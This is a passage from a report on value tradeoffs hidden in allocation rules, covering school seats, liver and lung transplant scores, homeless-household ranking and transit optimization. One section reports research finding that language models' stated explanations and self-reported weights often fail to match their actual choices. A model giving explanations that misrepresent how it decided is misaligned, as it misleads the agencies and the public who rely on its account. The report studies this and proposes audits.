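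The steady rate is an assumption that could be wrong. Someone who thinks a neighbour has already called may not bother, and that would make reporting look slower than it is.

If the city also divides its inspectors between A and B in proportion to calls, a tree in A counts 2.8 times as much as a tree in B, because A has 500 calls and B has 180 for the same number of trees. Removing duplicate calls brings the ratio back to 1 for trees that somebody reported, but it doesn't help trees that nobody reported.

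Liu and Garg found that the department's actual inspections were both inefficient and inequitable, and that making them fairer would reduce efficiency only slightly. In their main set-up, they measure response time from when an incident is reported. They add that a city could include estimated reporting delays in the same method if it wanted residents to wait equally long from when the incident happened. Deciding when to start measuring is therefore a choice about equity, though it looks like a detail of record-keeping.

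The department's published targets also give a misleading picture of its priorities. The target is eight days for illegal tree damage and 14 days for hazards, but inspectors generally reach hazards sooner because hazards are riskier on average. Many requests miss their target, and some never get an inspection.

Publishing the formula would not reveal differences in reporting between districts, because a formula that treats every report alike looks fair. To show them, the department would have to publish estimated reporting delays for each district next to its response times. It could check the estimates by sending inspectors to a random sample of streets, whether or not anyone had complained.

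### Boston's reserved seats

In Boston's school placement system, the rule was public and the data were sound. The city stopped using race in placement in 1999 and needed a compromise between parents who wanted neighbourhood schools and parents who wanted a free choice. Each school gave children living in its "walk zone" priority for half its seats and left the other half open to everyone, with a lottery to break ties. Because neighbourhood children also had a chance at the open seats, they should have filled well over half of a popular school, but for years they filled about half.

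Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, traced the puzzle to the order in which the system filled the seats. Suppose a school has ten seats, five of them reserved, and 20 applicants with lottery numbers from 1 to 20, where low numbers win. Children with odd numbers live in the walk zone, and the others live outside it.

| Rule | Reserved seats go to | Open seats go to | Walk-zone children admitted |
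|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | – | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| Reserved seats filled first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 |
| Open seats filled first | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 |

Boston filled the reserved seats first. They went to the five neighbourhood children with the best lottery numbers, all of whom would have got in anyway. The other neighbourhood children had numbers of 11 and up, so the open seats went to five children from outside the neighbourhood with better numbers. The school admitted the same ten children as it would have with no reserved seats.

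Filling the open seats first admits eight neighbourhood children, or seven if the odd and even lottery numbers are swapped. A fresh lottery for the open seats would be a partial remedy. Five neighbourhood children and ten others would compete for five seats, so the neighbourhood children would win between one and two of them on average, for a total of between six and seven seats.

The real figures follow the same pattern. The table covers 8,333 children who applied for the K1 kindergarten grade between 2009 and 2012.

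| Rule | Children assigned to a school in their walk zone |
|---|---|
| No priority | 46.2% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Half reserved, open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Dur and colleagues calculated that Boston could have matched its actual results by filling the open seats first and reserving only 5% to 10% of seats. They describe the system as "closer to a 10-90 compromise" than to the 50-50 one the city had announced. A second lottery would have raised the share only to 48.4% and left slightly more children without a place.

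Both orders are reasonable policies. Filling the reserved seats first guarantees neighbourhood children at least half the school, and changes nothing if they would have won half anyway. Filling the open seats first gives them half the school plus a share of the rest. Indian engineering colleges that reserve seats for disadvantaged castes do something close to filling the open seats first, because an applicant who qualifies without the reservation takes a regular seat. Boston's official policy led people to expect more than a guaranteed minimum.

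Dur and colleagues argue that a policy such as "half the seats are reserved" is incomplete unless it also states the order in which seats are filled. With the order included, anyone can replay the lottery on paper, so here a complete formula does contain the weight. Many readers would still miss it. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of reserve systems, and paid them for choosing the one that gave them the better chance of admission. Misunderstanding was widespread enough that people could end up supporting rules that worked against them. A school system can avoid this by publishing how many children would be admitted under each rule, as in the tables above.

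When the effect of the order became public, neighbourhood-school advocates were upset, while supporters of choice wanted either to keep the order or to abolish the reserved seats. Superintendent Carol Johnson proposed ending walk-zone priority, partly because a new system already limited families to schools fairly near home. The change took effect for the 2013–14 school year.

### Five years of a new liver

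Since 2018 the UK has used a national ranking to offer many donated livers to adults. For each liver, a program estimates how long every patient on the list would live with it and without it, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains why a rule that counts extra years of life, which ought to favour the young, did the reverse. The program looks only five years ahead because the developers had data only for that period. Most transplant patients survive nearly the whole five years, so the estimate with a transplant is about 4.5 years for almost everyone. The calculated benefit therefore depends mainly on how long patients would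 live without a transplant, and younger people with liver disease tend to live longer without one, so the program calculates a smaller benefit for them.

Among 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, the program predicted that those aged 60 or over would survive a median of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one. For those aged 25 to 49, it predicted 861 days and 1,573. The older group's median score was nearly twice the younger group's, 1,317 against 706, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by the UK's older measure.

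The five-year horizon therefore works as a weight on age. Suppose an older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one, and a younger patient would live 2.4 years without one and 30 with one. The 0.7 and 2.4 years are close to the Edinburgh medians, and the 12 and 30 years are made up.

| Years the score looks ahead | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
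| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 20 | 11.3 years | 17.6 years |
| No limit | 11.3 years | 27.6 years |

In this example, the older patient ranks first at any horizon shorter than about 14 years. A longer horizon would push older patients down the list, so any choice of horizon favors either older or younger patients. Doctors' forecasts are also less reliable over longer horizons.

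Waiting times changed as the mechanism predicts. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days under the old system, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap grew to 156 days under the new one. Offering also changed from regional to national at the same time, so the horizon may not explain all of the increase.

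The health service replied that the scheme saves lives. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the priority must be to stop people dying on the list, and that livers should go to "those who are most in need". Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. There is good evidence that the scheme saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that this is because of a better measure of need or the move to a national list.

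McGowan's defence also describes a different scheme from the official one. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, lists three goals the NHS considered: treating the sickest first, getting the most life out of each liver, and a mixture of the two called benefit. The NHS chose benefit. But because of the five-year limit, survival after a transplant makes little difference to the score, so in practice it ranks people mainly by need.

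Publishing the formula may not have been enough. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger people. A careful reader could therefore see whom the weight would disadvantage, but the warning changed nothing. The size of the weight was harder to see. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old on the waiting list, discovered it on a web calculator built by a surgeon's team, after the NHS had repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the score.

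The program also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years it rarely offered cancer patients a liver. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so no single coefficient in the formula looked wrong, and researchers could find the error only by running simulated patients through both models. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. Publishing scores for a range of example patients before the launch would have exposed both problems.

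Part of the weight also comes from what the score leaves out. It doesn't include quality of life, so years of pain or constant itching on the waiting list don't raise a patient's score. It also covers only livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half the total. Local transplant centres allocate most of the rest, so doctors can help some of the patients whom the national ranking passes over.

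In April 2025, seven patient groups asked the NHS to reconsider the cap and the weight on age, and to publish the calculation in a form patients could follow (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). A review was already under way. In *NLOS*, its response to a draft that September, PSC Support endorsed the draft's main recommendations: a simpler score centred on need, no unadjusted use of age, an appeals process, and a calculator open to patients and doctors. The charity also complained that the NHS had left some agreed changes undone for over five years.

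The review finished by the end of 2025. Its recommendations were accepted, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that it was moving to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's official page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the benefit score as the method for matching livers.

The same body has just changed its rule for hearts. From the second week of December 2026, children will get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and children were waiting five times as long. Doctors and families could object to that priority order because anyone could read it without doing any calculations.

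A needs-based liver score would remove much of older patients' advantage, since the Edinburgh groups were equally ill. It would also take no account of the extra years of life a 30-year-old could gain compared with a 65-year-old with the same blood results. The NHS would still have to decide whether those years should count, and could include its answer in the new score as a number.

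## Can a language model say what tradeoff it is making?

The UK's liver score was hard to read, but it was a formula, so researchers could run invented patients through it and see whom it favoured. A language model that ranks applicants or drafts a bus plan has no such formula. Nobody wrote down how much weight it should give a poor household relative to a large one, so an agency can only infer that weighting from the model's choices. The agency can ask the model for an explanation and will get a fluent one, but it is also generated text and may not match those choices.

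Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies these terms to language models, comparing the principles a model states when asked a general question with its decisions in concrete cases. If the two differ, an agency that publishes the model's explanation as the agency's policy will mislead the public.

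The risk depends on how the model is used. When a model ranks people, its revealed preferences determine who gets served. When it turns a plain-language brief into a formula for an optimizer, the formula shows the weights, though the model may have chosen them. When it advises planners, they make the decision but may not notice the tradeoff in the advice. Models can also play residents in simulated public meetings, where they give opinions but don't allocate services.

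### Ranking homeless households

In St. Louis, caseworkers decide which homeless households get intensive help, such as transitional housing. Official policy puts the most vulnerable first, and the city scores vulnerability with questionnaires. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the answers from about 1,600 questionnaires to two small language models, DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B is closely related to the model behind the Toronto child welfare scores. Each model compared households two at a time, and a standard method combined the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure. The table shows the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

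| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults (325) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families (698) | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people (561) | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next. Each run used a different random 40% of the possible pairs, which explains some of the difference. But households still averaged at least 130 comparisons each, so a judge with consistent criteria should have produced similar lists.

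The rankings were also only weakly correlated with the city's main questionnaire scores (between −0.20 and 0.22). When the researchers worked out which answers had most influenced each ranking, the list often included blank answers. The list changed from run to run, so no single explanation of how the model weighted the answers could have been right for both runs.

The models also did not match the caseworkers' decisions. Among single adults, the questionnaire score ranked a household that got intensive help above one that didn't 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama's rankings and about 52% for DeepSeek's. For families and young people, every method was close to chance.

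The researchers used small models because the records were confidential and had to stay on their own computers. Larger models may be more consistent, but a housing agency could face the same restriction.

In a separate test, eight models, including some larger ones such as GPT-4, judged each of ten public pairs of household profiles ten times and mostly repeated their answers. But the same model might favour the more vulnerable household in one pair and the household more likely to stay housed in another. Members of the public had done much the same in an earlier study. When the models saw only a forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, each had a clear preference, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household at lower risk, the opposite of putting the most vulnerable first. The standard prompt mentioned household need but gave no rule for ranking it.

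### Two checks on a ranking

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, propose two checks that an agency can run before it relies on a model's ranking. One looks for circles. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking fits its answers. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), counts these circles:

ζ = 1 − circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples

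An agency needs 435 comparisons to cover every pair among 30 cases. Those cases form 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be circular, meaning that the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that chose at random would make about a quarter of the triples circular and score roughly 0.09 for consistency, while a judge with no circular triples would score 1.

The other check runs the whole procedure twice and measures how closely the rankings agree. Three small models did the St. Louis task and an emergency-room task, which together covered four datasets. On every dataset, Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen had the most stable rankings, but Qwen also had the most circles on three of the four. An agency that ran only one of the checks would therefore have picked a different model depending on which one it ran.

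The remedy depends on which check fails. If a model's comparisons are rarely circular but its rankings vary, it probably needs to make more comparisons. If its comparisons are often circular, making more of them won't remove the contradictions. Neither check detects consistent bias, so a model that ranked households alphabetically would pass both.

### Steady choices can still be surprising

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, to allocate one kidney between two patients. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models that reason at length before answering gave it to the other patient 9.4% of the time, and the rest did so 24.7% of the time. Most configurations chose at random in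 nearly every trial.

In related scenarios, the models rated patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they rated allocation based on behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. A clinician who saw a model rate a patient as responsible could wrongly expect its recommendation to be based on that rating.

The result may not carry over to other scarce treatments, or even to other kidney cases. Hosseini and colleagues report that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found models rarely chose to flip a coin in a similar setting. They attribute the difference to their own scenario, in which the patients were otherwise identical. An agency can't assume that a model that randomises in one test will do so when patients differ in age or need.

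*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models' choices follow a general rule, such as maximising total benefit, helping the worst-off person most, or envy-freeness, under which nobody would prefer someone else's share. The choices sometimes satisfied one of these rules, but they often differed from people's and changed with the wording of the prompt.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients raised the return on the cost of the work, while spreading them out made the allocation more equal. The researchers concluded that most of the 20 models strongly favour efficiency. The table compares three of the 20 models with two simple rules.

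| Allocator | Evenness (1 − Gini index) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: next task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| Rule: next task to one of the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Grok 4 did worse than the sharing rule on both measures, so its result gives no exchange rate between them. GPT-5 earned a 14% higher return than the sharing rule but was less than half as even. The best model's return was 69.5, far below the performance rule's. So some of what looks like a preference for efficiency is probably poor allocation. Shi and colleagues found that several highly rated models kept trusting recipients' initial ratings over the recipients' actual results.

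### Does the explanation match the choice?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have asked the question in different ways. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked models to rank values such as privacy, then inferred a ranking from their choices in dilemmas about risky AI behaviour. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices. The choices were also more consistent than the statements, which is a reason to trust the choices more.

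The kidney study is a counterexample. The models' choices matched their stated view that allocation by behaviour is unfair. Models that rated the patient highly responsible usually acknowledged that responsibility in their written reasoning before setting it aside.

Neither study tests whether a model can report a weight as a number, which an agency needs in order to publish it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 example choices by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training examples never stated the weights. They then estimated the models' weights from new choices the models made, and separately asked the models to report the weights.

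GPT-4o's reports correlated with its actual weights at 0.54, accounting for about 29% of the variation. After the model was trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlation for characters outside those examples rose to 0.74, or about 55% of the variation. That is far better than guessing, but not accurate enough for a published policy. It is also unclear how the models produce these reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model may be recalling a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing the process behind its decision.

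Following a set of weights and reporting them are separate skills. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a similar experiment on an open model, Qwen3 32B. Partway through training, the model's choices tracked the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports tracked its own choices at only 0.25. With more training, the first figure rose only to 0.92, while the second rose to 0.83. Smaller versions of the model learned to choose well but never to report accurately.

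Atkinson and colleagues also found that in models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. Checking for this overlap requires access to the model's internals, which an agency renting a commercial model doesn't have.

The agency can copy the simpler half of these experiments by asking the model to choose between many invented cases, without asking it for an explanation, and calculating the weights that best fit its choices. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 choices to estimate each character's five weights. However, test choices have no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticized most earlier studies for this and required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, but those models were choosing which work to do, not whom to serve.

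### Five readings of "improve bus service fairly"

Suppose a mayor tells a language model to "improve bus service fairly" with six new buses. The town has three districts, each with one route that takes a bus an hour to complete.

| District | Residents | Residents without a car | Riders a day | Buses now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 30,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 9 |
| Eastside | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
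| Outskirts | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 2 |

At least five formulas fit the mayor's words, and each divides the buses differently. The last two formulas assume that the average wait is half the gap between buses and that the number of trips stays the same.

| What the optimizer aims for | Centre | Eastside | Outskirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of new buses per district | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New buses in proportion to residents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
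| Shortest possible wait in the worst-served district | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Least total waiting for today's riders | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Least total waiting for residents without a car | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The Outskirts could get four of the six buses or none. A model that returns one of these plans with a paragraph about fairness has made a decision that belongs to the mayor, and it could have written a reasonable paragraph for either plan. An optimizer can then solve the formula exactly, which may give the plan more authority than it deserves.

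*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, giving each of ten schools one of three start times. Spreading out the start times saves on buses, while keeping current times spares families disruption. In nearly 3,500 conversations, one language model played a principal, parent or official with hidden preferences, and another built and solved the optimization model. The schedule that best fit those preferences came up 65% of the time in conversation but only 17% of the time after a single exchange.

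The people were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for real parents. The test also measures whether the system satisfies one person, but a district has to combine the weights of the principal, the parents and the bus office, which is a political decision.

Even a precise brief can lead to the wrong tradeoff. In one of the study's examples, a principal gives the student load at the busiest start time twice the weight of the average change in start times. The load is measured in students and the change in minutes. If the model enters both unscaled, 50 fewer students at the busiest time count as much as an average change of 100 minutes, which is more than any possible schedule would cause. The principal's concern about disruption then has almost no effect on the choice of schedule.

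Researchers are building tools for both problems. *SAILOR* (2026) asks the user a limited number of questions to recover numbers missing from a brief, such as penalties. It measures success by whether the recovered problem has the same optimal value as the intended one, but different weights can give the same value and lead to different plans. *OptArgus* (2026) includes a checker that compares the written brief with the formula and flags mistakes such as maximising a cost instead of minimising it. The checker would flag little in the mayor's case, because all five formulas are consistent with "fairly".

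### Advice to transit planners

The Optibus agent, launched in June 2026, works much like the school scheduling system. A planner describes a goal in ordinary words, the agent turns it into rules and settings, and Optibus's older optimizer does the calculation. When asked how the agent decides which solution is most efficient, the company replied, "The agent is not making optimization decisions - you are" (Goldstein (2026), in *Optibus Agent Webinar*). A person must confirm every action.

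That division of work is sensible, but the settings can still contain a value judgment. *Launching Optibus Agent* (Levner, 2026) lists finding "the best routes and timetables to meet passenger demand" among the agent's uses. Meeting demand is a ridership goal, so a planner who cares about coverage would have to ask for something else. Goldstein reports accuracy above 95% across all interactions, which include tasks with a right answer, such as finding an available driver. A request for a fair timetable has no right answer to measure accuracy against.

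*An agentic system for LLM-driven public transportation analytics* (Borges, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that analysed bus data from Salvador, Brazil, and identified the segments with the most demand. The system recommended keeping buses evenly spaced and turning some back before the end of the route, instead of broadly expanding the fleet. Turning buses back early puts more service on the busy stretch, but unless the agency adds buses, people near the ends of the route get fewer. The recommendation may be good, but planners should see that reduction in service alongside it.

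### What an agency can require

The most important step is to settle the weights before the model sees any cases. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for heart transplants. It asks stakeholders to trade off six system-wide outcomes, including the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list, and uses their answers to optimize the allocation policy.

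How an agency asks board members about their priorities also matters. In an experiment where people had an AI model choose on their behalf, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that examples of their choices conveyed their preferences better than written instructions, and that people often didn't realise which worked better for them. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Neither study involved a public board, but both suggest showing board members several complete plans, as Milwaukee did with its maps, and calculating the weight their choice implies.

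A separate optimizer should then apply the weights. Drossman and colleagues found that agents with a tailored prompt and prepared tools reached better schedules in fewer exchanges than a general chatbot, though the gap narrowed with newer models. One tool lets the agent change the weights, which is useful while people are exploring options, but the agency should lock it once a board has voted. Their findings do not show that the public would accept the schedules.

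The agency should also rerun the task with reworded prompts. In the task-sharing experiment, DeepSeek-V3's evenness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when the model had to explain itself in one sentence. Threatening penalties for inequality raised evenness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered the return. But the kidney result held when the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin". If changing a few words changes who gets served, the agency shouldn't let the model rank anyone. No limit has been established for how much variation is acceptable, so the agency has to set one before it sees the results.

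Finally, the agency should log the brief, the formula, each weight, the person who approved it and the resulting plan. Optibus's platform already keeps searchable audit logs of past decisions, so adding the weights should be feasible. The case for logging is based more on reasoning than on experiments. If a model ranks people directly, the log should record every choice and the facts given to the model, because an analyst can estimate the weights from these but not reliably from the model's explanations.

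## What happened when public bodies put a stated tradeoff to work?

After an agency approves a set of weights, it still has to find out how they affect people. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for allocating donated organs, has done this for lungs since March 2023. It ranks patients by a published score and reports on who gets a transplant. Three cities have shorter histories with such tradeoffs: Boston with school start times, Flint with lead pipes, and New York with damaged trees.

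### A hundred points for lung patients

Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on every attribute, and the lung score is the sum of those ratings, each multiplied by its attribute's weight. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, publishes a guide that lets anyone calculate the score by hand. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026.

| Part of the score | Points from March 2023 | Points since May 2026 |
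|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a patient hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access (mostly for children, with some for past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

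Before 2023, a program sorted patients waiting for lungs into 36 classes and ranked them within each class. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) explained to OPTN's board that, because the classes changed at 250 nautical miles from the donor, a very ill patient at 251 miles could rank below a much healthier one at 249.

Nobody had chosen weights for that system, but its rankings implied some. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated them in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* by fitting a points formula to the old rankings. For adult donors, distance from the donor made up 81% of the score, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

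OPTN then asked people what the weights should be. In an exercise open to patients, professionals and the public, 196 people compared pairs of goals. Overall they favoured children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. They generally ranked efficiency low, except for respondents connected with organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

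OPTN's lung committee used these answers as a guide and tested ten sets of weights in simulations. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also mapped the tradeoffs between goals and found, for example, that raising the weight on children above 30% would not help them further. In the second round of simulations, deaths on the waiting list fell under all six sets of weights, and lungs travelled farther. The committee settled on equal weights for urgency and survival after a transplant, with 10% for efficiency. The weight on distance therefore fell from about four-fifths of the implied score to a tenth of the stated one.

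The committee also extended the horizon for survival after a transplant from one year to five, partly because people in the exercise thought one year was too short. The UK's liver score has the same five-year limit, which works against younger patients. By contrast, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant program in Tampa, argued in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the US lung score already disadvantages older people with scarred lungs. The liver score counts only the time a patient would gain, while the lung score awards separate points for long survival afterwards.

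### Half a point for blood type O

Patients with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anybody. The old classes protected type O patients by ranking patients with the donor's exact blood type ahead of compatible ones at the same distance. The 2023 score replaced that protection with points for being hard to match, and gave blood type a weight of 5.

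Type O patients never got near 5 points. The rating came from the formula

rating = (100^p − 1) ÷ 99

where p is the proportion of donors whose organs the patient cannot accept. The curve makes sense for antibodies, because some patients can accept only one donor in a hundred and receive almost the full weight. But a type O patient can accept about half of all donors. With p at 0.5, the rating is 0.09, which is worth 0.455 points. Blood type made up 5% of the published score and could not give anyone even half a point.

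The simulations missed this because of an error. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that they let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, compatible or not, so they predicted more transplants for type O patients. The real matching system screened out incompatible donors. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that, in OPTN's six-month monitoring, lung transplants rose by 11.2% overall but fell from 646 to 601 for type O patients.

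OPTN noticed the drop in its three-month report, held a two-week public consultation, and changed the points on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch. Type O patients got the full 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30. Transplants for type O patients rose 11.6% in the next three months, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The median distance between donor and transplant hospitals reached 417 nautical miles, up from 193 before the new score.

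Two years later, the correction looked incomplete. OPTN (2025) recorded in its October committee minutes that patients of every blood type were getting transplants at a higher rate than before 2023, and that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types O and B. But the other blood types had gained more than type O, so the gap had widened. New simulations suggested that giving blood type more weight would narrow the gap without increasing total deaths or travel, and the committee planned to make that change.

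The score as a whole seems to have saved lives. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reported that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. OPTN had also changed its distance rules in 2017, so the improvement can't all be credited to the score. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in early national studies.

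### How five points for distance became a large change

The published score determines who gets a lung only if procurement organisations follow the list. HRSA found in October 2025 that skipping patients had become more common after the new score arrived. Procurement organisations placed about 15% of lungs out of order in 2024. A score that counts distance less puts patients from more hospitals near the top of each list, and each hospital needs time to answer. One committee member calculated that offering a lung to the first 20 patients in turn could take at least 11 hours. One organisation placed five lungs out of order between January and mid-October 2025 and attributed four of them to time limits set by the donor's family or hospital.

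The board told the committee to simplify the logistics before doing anything more about blood type. On 17 November, the committee instead voted 12 to 0 to leave the score alone and watch the trend, because out-of-order placements were already falling and simulations suggested that changing the score would mean slightly fewer transplants for children and short patients (committee minutes, OPTN, 2025). When asked for a fallback, nine members chose to raise the weight on efficiency to 15%, and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (board minutes, OPTN, 2025).

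The change took effect on 7 May 2026. It is larger than a move from 10% to 15% suggests, because OPTN also replaced the curves that turn distance into points. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) let anyone calculate the difference. Under the old curves, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than a patient 400 nautical miles away. Under the new curve, the difference is 9 points.

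The points for urgency show what that costs in days of life. They also follow a curve, which rises steeply as death gets closer:

urgency rating = (25^(1 − days ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

where "days" is how long the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Suppose two adults differ only in urgency and distance. The nearer one, 400 miles from the donor, is expected to survive the whole year. Under the 2023 score, the other patient, 1,000 miles away, ranked first if expected to live fewer than about 275 days. Under the new score, the farther patient ranks first only if expected to live fewer than about 102 days.

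The extra weight on distance matters most where donors are scarce. A study of 3,917 candidates at 61 transplant centres, reported by Respiratory Therapy, found that patients in the western United States had fewer donors effectively available than patients in parts of the Midwest and South.

OPTN took the extra five points proportionally from every other part of the score, so type O patients went from 5 points to 4.72. A proportional cut looks neutral because it keeps the other goals in the same ratio to each other, but OPTN could have cut them differently. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, proposed taking all five points from children, lowering theirs from 20 to 15. Sinha argued that a child with 15 points would still outrank any adult.

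The ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, opposed the whole change. It said out-of-order placement of lungs had already returned to its earlier level by the time the board voted, and that OPTN had not finished the modelling its committee had asked for. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, helped nearly 350 people send objections shortly before the consultation closed on 3 July. Board members had worried that the improvement might last only while procurement organisations knew they were being watched. That worry was reasonable, but it was also a reason to keep watching for a few more months, especially since the board waited almost six months to implement its emergency measure anyway.

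The change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts it permanently. Early figures on deaths may not be enough to decide this. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the data for OPTN, warned the committee that too few patients die on the waiting list for a small change in deaths to show up quickly. Patients might instead wait longer and be sicker when they have surgery.

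### Boston's school start times

Boston Public Schools faced a simpler tradeoff that affected families much more immediately. As in San Francisco, a district can run fewer buses if its schools start at different times. Saving money this way means some children must start early, and the cheapest schedule may not be the healthiest, because teenagers naturally fall asleep and wake up later than young children.

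In 2017 the district asked researchers at MIT for help. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin first redesigned the bus routes, letting the district run 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year. They then built an optimizer that chose a start time for every school. It could trade bus costs against other aims, including later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children and a fairer distribution of the most popular times. The school committee set the priorities in a policy it passed unanimously in December 2017, and district officials chose the schedule.

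About 85% of schools would have changed their start time the following autumn. The share of high-school students starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to 94%. In exchange, many elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and let children out in the early afternoon, when many parents are at work.

Parents protested at meetings and signed petitions, and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule before the end of the month. The district kept the route savings because they didn't require families to change their daily routines.

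The modellers and some critics agree that the optimizer did what the district asked. The modellers point out that the old schedule gave popular times disproportionately to schools with more white and wealthier pupils, so almost any fairer schedule would take popular times from families who had them. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts wrote in the *Boston Globe* that officials, not the algorithm, were responsible for the plan and should have involved families earlier. After learning how unequal the old schedule had been, Ito gave the plan more credit but still criticised the process.

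Parents with fixed working hours had a good objection, whatever their income. Neither the average change in start time nor the number of students helped measures the burden of finding childcare at 1:15 every afternoon. A district could account for that burden only if it asked about it before running the optimizer. It could also limit how far any school's start time moves, which would save less money but spread the disruption over several years.

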